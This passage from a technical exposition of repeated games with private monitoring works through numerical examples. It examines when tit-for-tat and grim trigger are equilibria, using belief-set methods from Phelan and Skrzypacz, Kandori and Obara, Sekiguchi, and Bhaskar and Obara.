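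To see why both conditions matter, suppose first that only conditional independence holds. Let $q(a,a_2)$ be the probability that player 2 sees G when she plays $a$ and he plays $a_2$, and let $\hat m$ be her probability, after seeing her own signal, that he cooperated in the round just played. Then

$$m'=\hat m\,q(a,C)+(1-\hat m)\,q(a,D).$$

She learns something about his action from her signal, and his action affects what he probably saw, so her belief still depends on the past through $\hat m$. If his signal also doesn't depend on his own action, the two values of $q$ are equal and her belief no longer depends on $\hat m$.

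For example, suppose each player misreads the other's action with probability 0.05, independently of the other's errors. Player 2 then sees G with probability 0.95 if player 1 cooperates and 0.05 if she defects. She needs to remember only her own last action to know how likely he is to cooperate next.

After she cooperates, her belief is 0.95 whether she saw G or B, yet the copying strategy has her cooperate after G and defect after B. Both can be best only if she is indifferent between them. The same holds after she defects, when her belief is 0.05. Her gain from cooperating once instead of defecting is linear in her belief, so if it is zero at both 0.95 and 0.05, it is zero at every belief. The copying strategy can therefore be an equilibrium only for payoffs that make players always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The strategy can give a player a strict reason to respond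 to her signal only if the signal carries information about what her partner will do next.

### Payoffs for which the copying strategy works

Signals in the partnership game are informative in this way, so we only need to compare the belief ranges with the payoffs. For the moment, we keep the signal probabilities and change the payoffs. A player who cooperates now gets 1 with a good outcome and 0 with a bad one, while a player who defects gets 2.05 and −0.05. The discount factor is 0.9. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a player's expected payoff in one round is 0.900 if she alone defects, 0.880 if both cooperate, 0.601 if both defect and 0.453 if she alone cooperates.

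By the one-shot deviation principle, we need to consider only a player who changes her action once and then returns to the copying strategy. In the signal table, the two signals differ with the same probability whatever the players do. So if player 1 cooperates instead of defecting, the probability that both see G rises and the probability that both see B falls by the same amount, which is 0.4275 if player 2 cooperates and 0.1425 if he defects.

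Let $\Delta$ be the value to her of both seeing G instead of both seeing B, in units of a single round's payoff. If both see G, both cooperate in the next round, and if both see B, both defect. Joint cooperation in turn makes another pair of good signals more likely than joint defection does, by 0.57. Adding up the effects over all later rounds gives

$$\Delta=\frac{\beta\,\big[u_1(C,C)-u_1(D,D)\big]}{1-0.57\,\beta},$$

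which is 0.516 here. If player 2 is about to cooperate, cooperating instead of defecting changes her payoff by −0.020 now and by 0.4275 × 0.516 = +0.220 later, a gain of 0.200. If he is about to defect, it changes her payoff by −0.149 now and by +0.073 later, a loss of 0.075. She therefore prefers to cooperate if her belief is above

$$\frac{0.075}{0.200+0.075}=0.273$$

and to defect if it is below.

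Player 1's belief that player 2 will cooperate is at least 0.921 after a good signal, so cooperating is best, and at most 0.203 after a bad signal, so defecting is best. These bounds hold after every history, including those in which she has deviated, and in the first round she is certain that player 2 will cooperate. The copying strategy is therefore a sequential equilibrium. It gives each player a payoff of 0.812, compared with 0.601 from permanent defection.

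Tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium in this game for every discount factor above about 0.155 if reports were public, but with private signals and a cooperative start it is an equilibrium only between about 0.23 and 0.974. The upper limit exists because a more patient player has more reason to cooperate in the hope of ending a punishment early. As the discount factor rises, the belief above which she prefers to cooperate falls. Eventually it drops below some of the beliefs she can hold after a bad signal, and she then prefers to cooperate when the strategy requires her to defect.

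At a discount factor of 0.999, for instance, the cutoff is 0.180. A player who has seen GGB has a belief of 0.185, so she gains by cooperating once more before returning to the copying strategy. If she has seen BGB, her belief is 0.162 and she would lose by doing the same. To choose correctly, she has to remember what she saw three rounds ago, although her partner uses only his last signal.

### Payoffs for which it never works

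Under the original payoffs, cooperating brings 0.75 or −1 and defecting brings 1.4 or 0. The table shows how cooperating instead of defecting changes player 1's payoff in this case, and includes the first set of payoffs for comparison.

| Payoffs and discount factor | He cooperates: now | later | He defects: now | later | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2.05, −0.05; β = 0.9 | −0.020 | +0.220 | −0.149 | +0.073 | 0.273 |
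| 0.75, −1, 1.4, 0; β = 0.9116 | −0.094 | +0.086 | −0.642 | +0.029 | none |
| 0.75, −1, 1.4, 0; β close to 1 | −0.094 | +0.105 | −0.642 | +0.035 | 0.981 |

At a discount factor of 0.9116, a player would rather defect even if she were certain that her partner was about to cooperate. The incentive to cooperate has the same shortfall as with public reports.

With public reports, the copying strategy became an equilibrium once the discount factor reached about 0.948, but with private signals more patience doesn't help. Even an extremely patient player gains only 0.012 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 0.607 by cooperating with a defector, so she will cooperate only if the risk that he defects is below about 2 per cent. After a good signal in ordinary play, that risk is never below 2.8 per cent, because he may have misread the result. With these payoffs, the copying strategy isn't even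 a Nash equilibrium for any discount factor.

With a misreading probability of 0.025, tit-for-tat is thus an equilibrium under one set of payoffs but not another. In the first game, a player loses little by cooperating with a defector, so she is willing to cooperate over a wide range of beliefs about what the other player will do.

### Computing belief sets

The copying strategy was easy to check because one step of Bayes' rule gave narrow enough ranges of beliefs. Phelan and Skrzypacz turned such checks into a general method in their 2012 paper. In the earlier draft, they wrote that "no one knows" had been the literature's answer to whether tit-for-tat was an equilibrium for any particular version of the partnership game.

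Their method groups a player's possible beliefs by her own state. A belief set $M(\omega)$ contains the beliefs about the opponent that a player might hold while her own automaton is in state $\omega$. An operator, $T$, takes one collection of belief sets and produces the next:

$$T(M)(\omega')=\text{convex hull of }\{B(m,a,y): m\in M(\omega),\ (a,y)\text{ moves her from }\omega\text{ to }\omega'\}.$$

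The operator updates every belief in every current set for each action the player might take and each signal she might see. It then groups the results by the state she ends up in and takes the convex hull of each group. It includes actions that her strategy doesn't prescribe, because a sequential equilibrium must also hold after her own deviations.

For the copying strategy in the partnership game, each belief set is an interval. We start by allowing every belief from 0 to 1 in both states. Applying $T$ once gives the ranges found above, 0.921 to 0.972 in R and 0.035 to 0.203 in P. Applying $T$ to those ranges narrows them to 0.923 to 0.972 in R and 0.036 to 0.185 in P. Further applications don't change the third decimal.

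We then only need to check incentives at the extreme points of the sets, which for intervals are the two ends. The gain from deviating is linear in the belief, so if a player doesn't want to deviate at either end, she doesn't want to deviate anywhere in between. The extreme points are also enough to compute the next sets, because updating a mixture of two beliefs gives a mixture of the two updated beliefs. We therefore check four beliefs instead of the 1,048,576 histories of the tenth round and the histories of every other round. With more states, the sets become polygons or higher-dimensional shapes, and we check their corners.

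The sets don't depend on the payoffs or the discount factor, so the same four beliefs apply to every version of the game with the same signals and strategies.

Stricter versions of this test require a strategy to pass after fewer applications. Phelan and Skrzypacz point out that a belief-free equilibrium must pass with none, since each player's plan must be best at every conceivable belief. Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria must pass after one. With the first set of payoffs, the copying strategy also meets Kandori's condition.

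### How the game starts

The limiting sets describe beliefs after the game has run for a long time, and early beliefs can lie outside them. For example, a player who knows that her partner starts in R has belief 1. If she then cooperates and sees B, her belief falls to 0.203, which is still above the long-run maximum of 0.185.

Phelan and Skrzypacz allow a random start, in which a device privately recommends an initial state to each player. The recommendations may be correlated. If following the strategies is optimal after every recommendation and every later history, the result is a correlated sequential equilibrium. In the special case where everyone knows the initial states for certain, it is an ordinary sequential equilibrium.

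To test a particular start, they use a second operator that keeps all the earlier beliefs and adds the updated ones. The start works exactly when incentives hold at the extreme points of the limiting sets. They also prove that if any start works, so does one that imitates a long-running game by drawing the players' states from an invariant distribution, whose probabilities don't change after another round of play. A third operator finds all the workable starts at once. It begins with the beliefs at which a player is willing to follow the strategy now, then repeatedly removes those that could lead to a belief at which she isn't.

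Their own tit-for-tat example has the same signals as the partnership game, except that the project succeeds with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45 when only one partner cooperates. A good outcome adds 1 to a player's payoff, cooperating subtracts 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The belief sets are 0.923 to 0.972 in R and 0.036 to 0.189 in P, and the cutoff is 0.704. Tit-for-tat is a sequential equilibrium if both players start in R or both start in P, but not if they knowingly start in different states, because the one who should cooperate is certain that the other will defect.

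When the probability of misreading rises from 0.025 to 0.04, tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium for any start. In the earlier draft's calculations, a player in R may then be only 88.3 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate, which is below the cutoff, now 91.8 per cent. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium at a misreading probability of about 0.038.

Reducing the payoff loss from cooperating can also break an equilibrium. If the loss is 0.357 instead of 0.4, the cutoff falls to about 0.196. The long-run sets still satisfy the test, but a player who began in R, certain that her partner did too, has belief 0.203 after a bad signal in round one. Under tit-for-tat she should defect, but her belief is above the cutoff, so she prefers to cooperate. Starting with mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, although starting with mutual defection, which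 gives the lowest payoff of any start, still is.

Some initial doubt solves this problem. Suppose the device recommends R to both players with probability 0.8, P to both with probability 0.14, and R to one and P to the other with probability 0.03 each way. A player told to start in R then believes with probability 0.964 that her partner is also in R. If she sees B, her belief falls to 0.185, low enough for her to defect. She more readily believes that her partner has moved to P if she had some doubt about him at the start. The same effect occurs with the first set of payoffs above when the discount factor is between about 0.974 and 0.994. In that range, starting with certainty that both players will cooperate fails, but starting from mutual defection works.

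### One round of memory or two

Phelan and Skrzypacz's model of two firms that set prices in secret is a harder test. Each firm chooses a price between 0 and 4 and sees only how many customers it gets. There are usually five customers in total, but with a small probability ε there are more or fewer. Each customer usually chooses the cheaper firm, but with some small probability chooses the other.

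In one strategy, a firm charges 4 unless it sold to nobody or to five customers in the last round, in which case it charges 0 for one round. Like the copying strategy, this uses only the last signal. With a production cost of 1 per customer and a 0.05 chance that a customer chooses the more expensive firm, the strategy is an equilibrium for ε up to 0.04 if the start is suitably random. When ε is 0.04, it is not an equilibrium from any start that both firms know for certain.

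The problem arises after a firm charges 0 instead of the prescribed 4 and gets only one customer. If it was certain that its rival was charging 4, the best explanation is that only one customer existed, so the rival sold to nobody and is about to start a price war. The firm then assigns a probability of only 0.104 to the rival charging 4 next, too low to justify charging 4 itself, although tit-for-tat requires it to do so after its single sale. If the firm had been only 99.4 per cent sure beforehand, it would also consider the possibility that the rival had charged 0 and sold to some customers as well. The probability would then be 0.265, which is high enough to justify charging 4.

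If production costs nothing, a single round at a price of 0 is too mild a punishment, because the firms only lose one round of profit. They need to keep prices at 0 until both of the last two rounds have had normal sales, so they must remember two rounds. This strategy would work if sales figures were public. With private figures, it works only if ε is below 4 in 10 million when customers choose the more expensive firm with probability 0.1, and below 4 in a billion when that probability is 0.05.

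The history that causes the failure consists of two deviations and some very unlikely sales. A firm charges 0 when it should charge 4, and still sells to nobody. Almost certainly all five customers went to its rival, which will therefore start a price war too. There is a tiny chance that there was only one customer, in which case the rival had normal sales and will go on charging 4. In the next round the firm charges an intermediate price and attracts most of the customers. This would be very unlikely if the rival was charging 0, but not if it was charging 4, so the firm now believes with probability of about one half that there was only one customer in the earlier round. Under the strategy, the firm should charge 0 for another round, but given this belief it prefers a higher price.

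Such a history almost never happens, but sequential equilibrium requires the strategy to be optimal after it. This requirement is harder to meet when customers are more predictable, because a firm that cuts its price and loses every customer then has more reason to suspect that the total was unusual. If firms remember only one round, their next prices depend entirely on their latest sales. If they remember two, a firm must also work out whether its rival is at the same stage of the punishment.

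Phelan and Skrzypacz also tried a strategy in which the firms take turns undercutting each other. It fails with private signals because its belief sets overlap, so a player can hold the same belief in two states that prescribe different actions.

### A one-round rule that needs different signals

One-round strategies don't always require signals that nearly match. The earlier draft of Phelan and Skrzypacz has an example in which two people want to go to the same event, but one prefers ballet and the other hockey. Each repeats her last choice after a good outcome and switches after a bad one, so her strategy uses only her last action and last signal.

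If the two players make the same choice, both get a good outcome with probability 0.9. If they make different choices, exactly one of them gets a good outcome with probability 0.9. That player stays with her choice and the other switches, so they choose the same event next time. After a bad outcome, a player who thinks the two chose differently can infer that the other probably had a good outcome and will stay with her choice. The strategy passes the test. The belief sets for the probability that the other player will choose ballet are 0.900 to 0.988 and 0.012 to 0.110.

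This would fail if signals were almost public. After a mismatch, both players would usually see the same outcome, so they would both stay or both switch and remain mismatched.

### Testing automata with a POMDP solver

Kandori and Obara took a related approach in a 2010 manuscript, *Towards a Belief-Based Theory of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, using the theory of POMDPs to find equilibria in which an automaton describes players' behavior as long as they follow their strategies. After a deviation, a player may act on her exact belief, which could take infinitely many automaton states to describe. Phelan and Skrzypacz's 2012 test is stricter because it requires the same automaton to prescribe the right action after deviations too.

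Iwasaki and colleagues describe a version of the procedure in which a player returns to some state of her automaton after any deviation. They first solve a set of linear equations for her payoff at each combination of her own state and her opponent's. These payoffs determine her expected payoff from starting in each of her states, given any belief about her opponent's state.

The test next compares these payoffs with those of every one-shot extension, a concept from Kandori and Obara. A one-shot extension takes any action now and then, after each possible signal, continues from any state of the automaton. With two actions, two signals and two states, there are eight one-shot extensions. For each state, the test records the beliefs at which starting there is at least as good as all eight. If no history can lead to a belief outside the recorded sets, the automaton forms an equilibrium. With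 the first set of payoffs in the partnership game, the recorded beliefs for the copying strategy run from 0.273 to 1 in R and from 0 to 0.273 in P.

Kandori and Obara didn't provide a program for applying their idea. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012), which they wrote with Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, presents one built around a standard POMDP solver. The program takes a description of the game and an automaton, and determines whether the automaton forms a symmetric equilibrium.

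They applied it to a prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect monitoring, in which each player receives a signal of the other's action and the signal is usually right. With almost-public monitoring, the players' signals usually match each other. Tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium when signals are almost public, but not when monitoring is nearly perfect. Suppose player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects. With nearly perfect monitoring, player 2 probably sees that player 1 cooperated and will cooperate next, while player 1 probably sees that player 2 defected and should defect next under tit-for-tat. But player 1 knows that player 2 will probably cooperate, and would often do better to cooperate too. With almost-public signals, both players probably see the same outcome and take the same action next.

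Joe and colleagues went through all 5,832 automata with at most three states. Only eleven could form an equilibrium over a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities, and only one of those was more efficient than grim trigger. Under this strategy, which they call two-period mutual punishment, a player starts by cooperating, defects after seeing a defection, and cooperates again once she has seen two defections in a row. Waiting for those two defections helps the players return to cooperation together.

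The version with one period of punishment was too forgiving to be an equilibrium in their game. Iwasaki and colleagues later found the exact conditions under which it is an equilibrium when monitoring is nearly perfect. If the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and $1+x$ for defecting on a cooperator, these conditions reduce to a discount factor of at least $x$ as the monitoring errors vanish.

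Like grim trigger, both of these punishment strategies lack finite recall. After a good signal, a cooperating player keeps cooperating and a player at the start of a punishment keeps waiting for defections, so an old bad signal still affects play after a long run of good ones.

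## Grim trigger with private signals

Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until her first bad signal and then defects forever, whereas under the copying strategy she responds to a bad signal for only one round. With public reports, grim trigger is still an equilibrium of the partnership game at any discount factor above about 0.733. But with private signals, a player who sees a bad signal doesn't know whether her partner saw one too, and every later signal changes her estimate of how likely that is.

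### How the beliefs move

Let $m$ be the probability that player 1 gives to player 2 still being in R, where he cooperates. He stays there only if he sees G. If player 1 cooperates and sees G herself, her new belief is

$$m'=\frac{0.855625\,m}{0.88\,m+0.4525\,(1-m)},$$

and if she defects and sees G, it is

$$m'=\frac{0.428125\,m}{0.4525\,m+0.31\,(1-m)}.$$

Suppose both players start in R and know it. The table follows player 1 through a long run of good signals after three different beginnings.

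| Good signals after round one | G in round one, cooperates throughout | B in round one, then defects | B in round one, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.257 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.317 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.382 | 0.613 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.574 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.739 | 0.937 |
| Limit | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.943 |

The middle column describes a player who follows grim trigger. She saw B, concluded that her partner had probably seen it too, and began to defect. But she keeps seeing good signals, which are more likely if he is cooperating (0.4525) than if he isn't (0.31), so she becomes more confident that he is still cooperating. Her belief that he is levels off at 0.829 because in every round he may have seen a bad signal that she didn't.

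The player in the last column should be defecting but cooperates by mistake. Good signals are then more informative, since they have probability 0.88 if her partner is cooperating and 0.4525 if he isn't. Her belief rises to 0.943, and the belief of the player who never saw B falls to the same value. Both players apply the same formula each round, and it moves every starting belief except zero towards that value.

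Whether this matters depends on the belief at which player 1 prefers to cooperate. At a discount factor of 0.9116, her payoffs for the rest of the game are as follows.

| | Partner follows grim trigger from R | Partner defects forever |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows grim trigger from R** | 0.4699 | 0.3374 |
| **She defects forever** | 0.4640 | 0.4340 |

Grim trigger gains her only 0.0058 against a partner who is still cooperating and loses her 0.0966 against one who has stopped. She therefore prefers it only if she believes her partner is still cooperating with probability above 0.0966/(0.0966 + 0.0058) = 0.943.

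### Two players with nearly the same belief

Phelan and Skrzypacz chose the payoffs and the discount factor so that the cutoff equals the limit of the beliefs. They wanted to show that players can strictly prefer to follow grim trigger in every round even as their gain from doing so shrinks towards zero.

Under grim trigger, a player who has seen only good signals should cooperate, while one who saw B first and then cooperated by mistake should defect. Yet after enough rounds their beliefs are almost identical. A player's best action depends on her past only through her belief about her partner's state, and the gain from cooperating changes continuously with that belief. So if the first player gained at least some fixed amount by cooperating, however long the game had lasted, the second would eventually gain nearly as much and couldn't strictly prefer to defect.

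An equilibrium is uniformly strict if, after every history, the prescribed action is better than any other by at least some fixed amount. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that grim trigger can't be a uniformly strict equilibrium with cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma with two actions and two private signals, if the signals have full support and a cooperator is more likely to see G when her partner also cooperates. The formula that updates the belief $m$ after a player cooperates and sees G is increasing and concave in $m$ and equals zero at zero, so it has at most one other fixed point. If it has none, a long run of good signals drives the belief to zero, and the player ends up cooperating with someone she is sure is defecting. If it has one, the beliefs of players in both states can come arbitrarily close to it.

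Grim trigger can still be an equilibrium in the weaker sense if players are exactly indifferent at the resting point, as in the special example. A device privately tells each player where to start. It puts both in R with probability 0.88, both in P with probability 0.10, and one in each state with probability 0.01 for each of the two arrangements. A player told to start in R assigns probability 0.989 to her partner also starting there. As good signals arrive, her belief falls to 0.967, 0.955 and 0.949 but stays above the resting point, 0.943, so she strictly prefers to cooperate in every round. Her gain from cooperating roughly halves each time, from 0.0047 to 0.0024, 0.0013 and 0.0007. The belief of a player in P approaches the same point from below, and she strictly prefers to defect, by an amount that also shrinks towards zero.

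The device has to leave some initial doubt. If both players were certain of starting in R, a player who defected in round one and then saw G would have a belief of 0.946. Grim trigger requires her to keep defecting, but she would do better to cooperate. With the device, her belief after the same mistake and signal is 0.939, just low enough for defection to be optimal. Initial doubt helped tit-for-tat in the same way. Phelan and Skrzypacz also recognize the effect in the work of Sekiguchi and of Bhaskar and Obara, discussed below.

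The example fails if the discount factor changes slightly. At a discount factor of 0.90, the cutoff is 0.953, and a player who has seen only good signals wants to defect after the third one. At 0.92, the cutoff is 0.935, and the players who should cooperate want to do so. But a player who saw B and then mistakenly cooperated through ten good signals has a belief of about 0.937 and also wants to keep cooperating.

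The failure at a discount factor of 0.90 is more serious than the one at 0.92. At 0.90, a player wants to deviate after a history that arises when everybody follows the strategy, so grim trigger isn't even a Nash equilibrium. At 0.92, she wants to deviate only after her own mistakes. If both players start in R, grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium of the partnership game at every discount factor from 0.9116 upwards. A player who defects as the strategy prescribes never becomes more than 82.9 per cent sure that her partner is cooperating, and the cutoff never falls below about 0.834, however patient she is.

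### When less noise makes things worse

That margin is small and depends on the noise. In the partnership game, grim trigger does worse as private signals come closer to a shared report, even though it works when the report is shared.

If the probability of misreading the project's result falls from 0.025 to 0.01 while the discount factor stays at 0.9116, cooperation lasts longer and is worth more, so the cutoff belief for cooperating falls to 0.778. A player who sees B in round one believes with probability 0.092 that her partner is still cooperating. If she defects as the strategy requires but keeps seeing G, her belief rises to 0.809 after eleven good signals, and she would do better to start cooperating again. This history can arise without any deviation, so grim trigger is no longer a Nash equilibrium. At this discount factor, it is one only if the probability of misreading lies between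 about 0.019 and 0.025. Above that range cooperation is too risky, and below it a player who should keep punishing can become confident enough in her partner's cooperation to prefer cooperating herself.

Mailath and Morris give a condition for grim trigger to remain an equilibrium when private signals are almost public. Let a good signal have probability $p$ if both players cooperate, $q$ if one does and $r$ if neither does. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 3 and cooperating with a defector −1. With public signals, grim trigger is a strict equilibrium if $3p-2q$ is positive and the discount factor exceeds $1/(3p-2q)$. They then give each player a private copy of the signal. If the two copies differ rarely enough, grim trigger remains a Nash equilibrium when $q<r$ but not when $q>r$.

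The reason is how player 1's beliefs change over the history just described, in which she sees a bad signal, defects, and then sees a long run of good signals. While she defects, a good signal has probability of about $q$ if player 2 is cooperating and $r$ if he is defecting, so each one multiplies the odds that he is still cooperating by about $q/r$. If $q>r$, the odds grow. They may start very low, because player 2 almost certainly saw the bad signal too, but full support means they never start at zero, so a long enough run makes her nearly certain that he is cooperating. If $q<r$, each good signal makes it more likely that he is defecting, and she is happy to keep defecting.

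Mailath and Morris also check two other histories. In the first, player 1 saw a bad signal and then sees more of them while defecting. She has reason to keep defecting even when $q<r$. Bad signals are then evidence that player 2 has been cooperating, but she is confident that he also saw the latest one and will therefore defect from now on. In the second, a player has always cooperated and seen only good signals, and has no reason to stop cooperating.

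In the partnership game, $q$ is 0.4525 and $r$ is 0.31, so the game belongs to the failing case. Joint projects normally do, because a second defector makes success even less likely. The condition $q<r$ requires a good signal to be more likely when both players defect than when only one does, which could happen if the signal indicated whether their actions matched.

Grim trigger can fail to be an equilibrium even when $q<r$. In a second example, Mailath and Morris let player 1 distinguish two kinds of good signal, while player 2 still sees only good or bad. Grim trigger treats the two kinds alike, but they can affect player 1's beliefs differently. Suppose the total probability of a good signal is 0.4 if one player cooperates and 0.5 if neither does, so that $q<r$, but the probability of the first kind is 0.2 if one cooperates and 0.1 if neither does. Each signal of the first kind that player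 1 sees while defecting then roughly doubles the odds that player 2 is cooperating, and ten in a row multiply them by about a thousand. After enough of these signals, she wants to cooperate again, so grim trigger fails. Signals of the second kind lower the odds, but a long enough run of the first kind breaks the equilibrium, however rare it is, because she can reach it by following her strategy.

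The second example is more worrying because an analyst who observes only good and bad results could easily overlook this distinction. Mailath and Morris had already concluded in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* that grim trigger often fails in games arbitrarily close to one with public signals. The next section covers the general theorems behind these failures.

### Letting play depend on the belief

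At a discount factor of 0.92, grim trigger in the partnership game prescribes suboptimal actions to a player only after that player has deviated from it. The kind of completion introduced in the first section fixes this by keeping grim trigger's behavior on the path of play and using a belief threshold to choose actions everywhere else.

This threshold strategy coincides with grim trigger as long as the player makes no mistakes. Good signals keep a cooperator's belief above 0.943, one bad signal drops it to 0.203 or less, and it never rises above 0.829 while she defects. After a mistake, the threshold strategy prescribes the best action given her actual belief. It is a sequential equilibrium at every discount factor of 0.9116 or higher. Bhaskar and Obara call such strategies belief-based because what a player does from now on depends only on her belief about what her partner will do from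 now on.

The partnership game makes the repair easy because the partners' signals are strongly correlated. Bhaskar and Obara study the harder case in which each player gets a signal of the other's action and the signals may be independent. Write $\varepsilon$ for the probability that player 1 alone gets a wrong signal, which is also the probability that player 2 alone does, and $\xi$ for the probability that both do. If player 2 cooperates for certain in round one and player 1 cooperates but sees a defection, she knows that her signal is wrong. The probability that his was right, so that he is still cooperating, is

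$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\xi}.$$

With independent errors of 1 per cent each, a player who sees a bad signal in round one believes with probability 0.99 that her partner is still cooperating. After a very long run of good signals, this belief tends to 0.9899. She is therefore more confident after the bad signal than after a thousand good ones, and no cutoff on her belief can make her punish in the first case and cooperate in the second. She will dismiss the bad signal as noise. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) points out that her partner can then defect in round one without being punished, so the equilibrium unravels.

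If both players are certain to start by cooperating, grim trigger therefore needs positively correlated errors, so that a player who misreads has reason to think her partner misread too. The exact requirement is $\varepsilon^2<\xi(1-3\varepsilon-2\xi)$, along with a cutoff in the right range. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\xi=0.005$, her belief after a first bad signal is 0.667, and any cutoff between 0.667 and 0.990 works.

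### Starting at random

With independent signals, the solution is to make a first bad signal believable. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, gave the first proof that nearly full cooperation is possible with private signals and discounting, assuming small errors, patient players and a restriction on the payoffs. In *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000), Sekiguchi explains the idea again and shows that the payoff restriction was unnecessary. He also cites Matsushima's 1991 result that, with independent signals, players in a pure-strategy equilibrium must in general play a one-round equilibrium in every round, so they in general have to randomize to cooperate.

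In Sekiguchi's construction, each player randomizes once, before round one, choosing grim trigger with probability $\pi$ and permanent defection with probability $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ makes the other player indifferent between the two. A bad signal in round one may then mean that the partner chose permanent defection, and if errors are rare, this is more likely than an error.

If the error rate is again 1 per cent and $\pi$ is 0.9, player 1's belief that her partner is following grim trigger and still cooperating rises from 0.9 to 0.989 when she cooperates and sees a good signal. If she sees a bad signal instead, it falls to 0.083. She is willing to cooperate after the good signal and to defect after the bad one.

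In later rounds, the initial randomization no longer makes a bad signal credible, but Sekiguchi shows why she still responds to one. Suppose she has seen many good signals and then a bad one. She may have misread him while he was still cooperating, or he may have misread her one round earlier and stopped cooperating, in which case she has correctly seen him defect. Each explanation takes exactly one error, so they are equally likely. In every other explanation he is also defecting, so her belief that he is still cooperating is at most one half, and any cutoff above one half makes her switch. With these errors, the belief is about 0.49 even after an endless run of good signals.

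She also has good reason to keep defecting. In the partnership game, a defector who saw G could think her partner had also seen G and missed her defection. Here her partner gets a signal of her action and almost certainly sees a defection. With $\pi=0.9$, a player who defects in round one assigns probability 0.010 to her partner cooperating in round two, even if she saw him cooperate in round one.

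Bhaskar and Obara turn this into an explicit sequential equilibrium by using the threshold strategy, where $\pi$ serves as the initial belief, the cutoff, and the probability of cooperating exactly at the cutoff. They prove that this is a sequential equilibrium if $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are both below one sixth and $\pi$ lies between one half and the long-run belief after good signals. Sekiguchi instead first finds a Nash equilibrium, which lets him ignore histories that follow a player's own deviations, and then uses full support to obtain a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

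### Patience and efficiency

The randomization lowers payoffs because each player defects from the start with probability $1-\pi$. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets $1+g$ and the cooperator gets $-l$. The equilibrium is nearly efficient only if $\pi$ is close to 1, which happens when the discount factor is only slightly above $g/(1+g)$, the lowest value at which grim trigger is an equilibrium with perfect monitoring.

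More patience lowers the players' payoffs. With $g=l=1$ and negligible errors, a discount factor of 0.526 gives $\pi=0.9$ and a payoff of 0.853, while a discount factor of 0.6 gives $\pi=0.667$ and a payoff of 0.533. More patient players value continued cooperation more, so each must start by defecting more often to keep the other indifferent.

Ellison solves this problem by making patient players behave like impatient ones. The players split the repeated game into several separate games and play one round of each in turn. With a discount factor of 0.95 and thirteen games, they play each game every thirteen rounds, so its effective discount factor is 0.95¹³, or 0.513. Then $\pi$ is 0.948 and the payoff is 0.923. If the players can all see a public random draw, they can instead use it to restart the game from time to time, so that punishments don't last forever.

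With these devices, Bhaskar and Obara approximate full cooperation for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs, as long as monitoring is accurate enough. Players must be very patient unless they can use a public draw, in which case any discount factor above $g/(1+g)$ is enough.

They also approximate every feasible payoff above what each player can guarantee herself, but under stronger conditions: the public draw, a discount factor above both $g/(1+g)$ and $l/(1+l)$, and one of two further assumptions. Either both players misread at the same time at least as often as a given player misreads alone ($\xi\ge\varepsilon$), or $g\ge l$ and the errors aren't too negatively correlated.

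The main step is to favor player 1 as much as possible. She defects while player 2 cooperates with probability close to 1, until a public draw ends the phase. She then starts grim trigger if her last signal showed cooperation and defects forever otherwise, so player 2 is rewarded for cooperating in the last round. Since he can't tell which round will be the last, he is willing to cooperate in all of them. The payoffs are close to $(1+g+l)/(1+l)$ for her and zero for him.

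Obara (1999) had already mixed grim trigger with permanent defection in games with many players. In the joint paper, a player starts to defect as soon as she gets a bad signal about anybody. For three or more players, the proof also assumes that, however accurate the signals are, any bad signal leaves her with substantial doubt about whether everybody else is still cooperating. Independent signals can satisfy this assumption.

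Sekiguchi applies the same idea to barter. Several traders stand in a circle, and each consumes goods from the next and privately observes their quality. A trader who makes no effort suffers only after defection has spread around the whole circle, so with $n$ traders the condition on the discount factor $\delta$ becomes $\delta^{\,n-1}>g/(1+g)$. For $g=1$, two traders need $\delta>0.5$ and four need $\delta>0.794$.

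### Unlimited memory

None of these equilibria has finite recall, since the threshold strategy behaves like grim trigger on the path of play. After mistakes, the strategy needs more than grim trigger's two states, because a player's belief can take infinitely many values.

In the partnership game with a discount factor of 0.95, the cutoff is 0.903. Suppose a player sees a bad signal in round one but mistakenly keeps cooperating and sees only good signals from then on. Under the threshold strategy, she should defect until she has seen seven good signals, and then cooperate. If the game began with two bad signals, she needs twelve good signals. Each further bad signal at the start raises the number, so no fixed window of recent signals is long enough to determine what she should do.

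### The objection to mixing

Mailath and Morris raise a different concern about repairs that use randomization. Bhaskar and van Damme, and separately Ely, showed that players can approximate trigger strategies in games with nearly public signals by mixing. But those equilibria require a player to change her mixing probabilities between histories even though each action's payoff is the same after both. Mailath and Morris find this "arguably implausible", since nothing in her own situation explains the change. Mixing is often defended as the result of small private variations in payoffs that the model leaves out, but these would produce the same probabilities after both histories. Mailath and Morris cite work suggesting that these strategies often can't be sustained when the model includes such variations.

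The objection has less force against the two-player equilibrium of Bhaskar and Obara. Its players randomize only at the start, unless a later belief happens to equal $\pi$ exactly. Because the strategy is a function of the belief, two histories that lead to the same belief always lead to the same behavior. Sekiguchi mentions an argument by Bhaskar that favors these simple mixtures over equilibria in which players randomize in almost every round. It is still hard to explain why a player would choose the probability $\pi$. She is indifferent in round one, so any other probability would serve her equally well, and she picks $\pi$ only because it keeps her partner indifferent.

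## Strict strategies: why long memory fails when signals are private

In applied work, economists who use repeated games to explain cartels or trade usually propose a particular strategy. Typically, a bad signal sends everyone into the same punishment, and nobody is ever indifferent between two actions. General theorems by Mailath and Morris and by Phelan and Skrzypacz show that private signals disrupt most such strategies with long memory, not just grim trigger.

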